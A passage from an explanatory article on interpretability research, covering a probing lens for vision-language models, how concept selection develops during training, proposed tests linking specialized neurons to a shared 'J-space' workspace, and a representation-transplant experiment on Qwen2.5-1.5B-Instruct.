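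In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) extended the lens to models that process both pictures and text. Engineers often build such a model by connecting a vision network to a language model and training them to work together, which is close to VanRullen and Kanai's plan. The new lens translates states from both parts into the same vocabulary. For a photograph of a bicycle, it can find "bicycle" in the matching part of the vision network's output, before the language model has processed the question.

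Huang and Wang also examined one such model at several stages of training. Concepts became readable early, but the model learned only later to select them reliably according to the question. For example, a question about an object's colour should make its colour more accessible than its name. A specialist's information may therefore be usable for some time before the rest of the system uses it well. Karmiloff-Smith made a similar claim about children's skills.

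### Linking specialized neurons to the J-space

The J-space would be a much better example of a workspace with learned specialists if researchers could identify the specialists that write to it and read from it. The task-specific neurons that Han and colleagues found are obvious candidates. Gurnee and colleagues found that J-space directions connect more strongly, and to more neurons, than other directions do. In the middle of the workspace band, the next layer's neurons amplify J-space directions about ten times as much as random ones. But this finding concerns neurons in general, and wide connections don't show that the neurons for physics exchange information with those for social reasoning.

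A direct test would first disable the neurons for one kind of reasoning, such as social reasoning. This should remove conclusions about people's feelings or intentions from the J-space and leave its other contents largely intact. In a task that also needs a second kind of reasoning, swapping one such conclusion for another should change the activity of the neurons for that second kind. Even these results wouldn't show whether those neurons had combined the conclusion with information of their own or only passed it on.

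He and Wu's method could help settle that question, and they name the representations found in large models as its natural next target. They have already tried it on an ordinary transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in a task where the model produces a name and later looks up that person's code in a table. After they transplanted the internal representation of a different name, the model gave the new name's code from the original table in 71 of 128 answers, up from 12.
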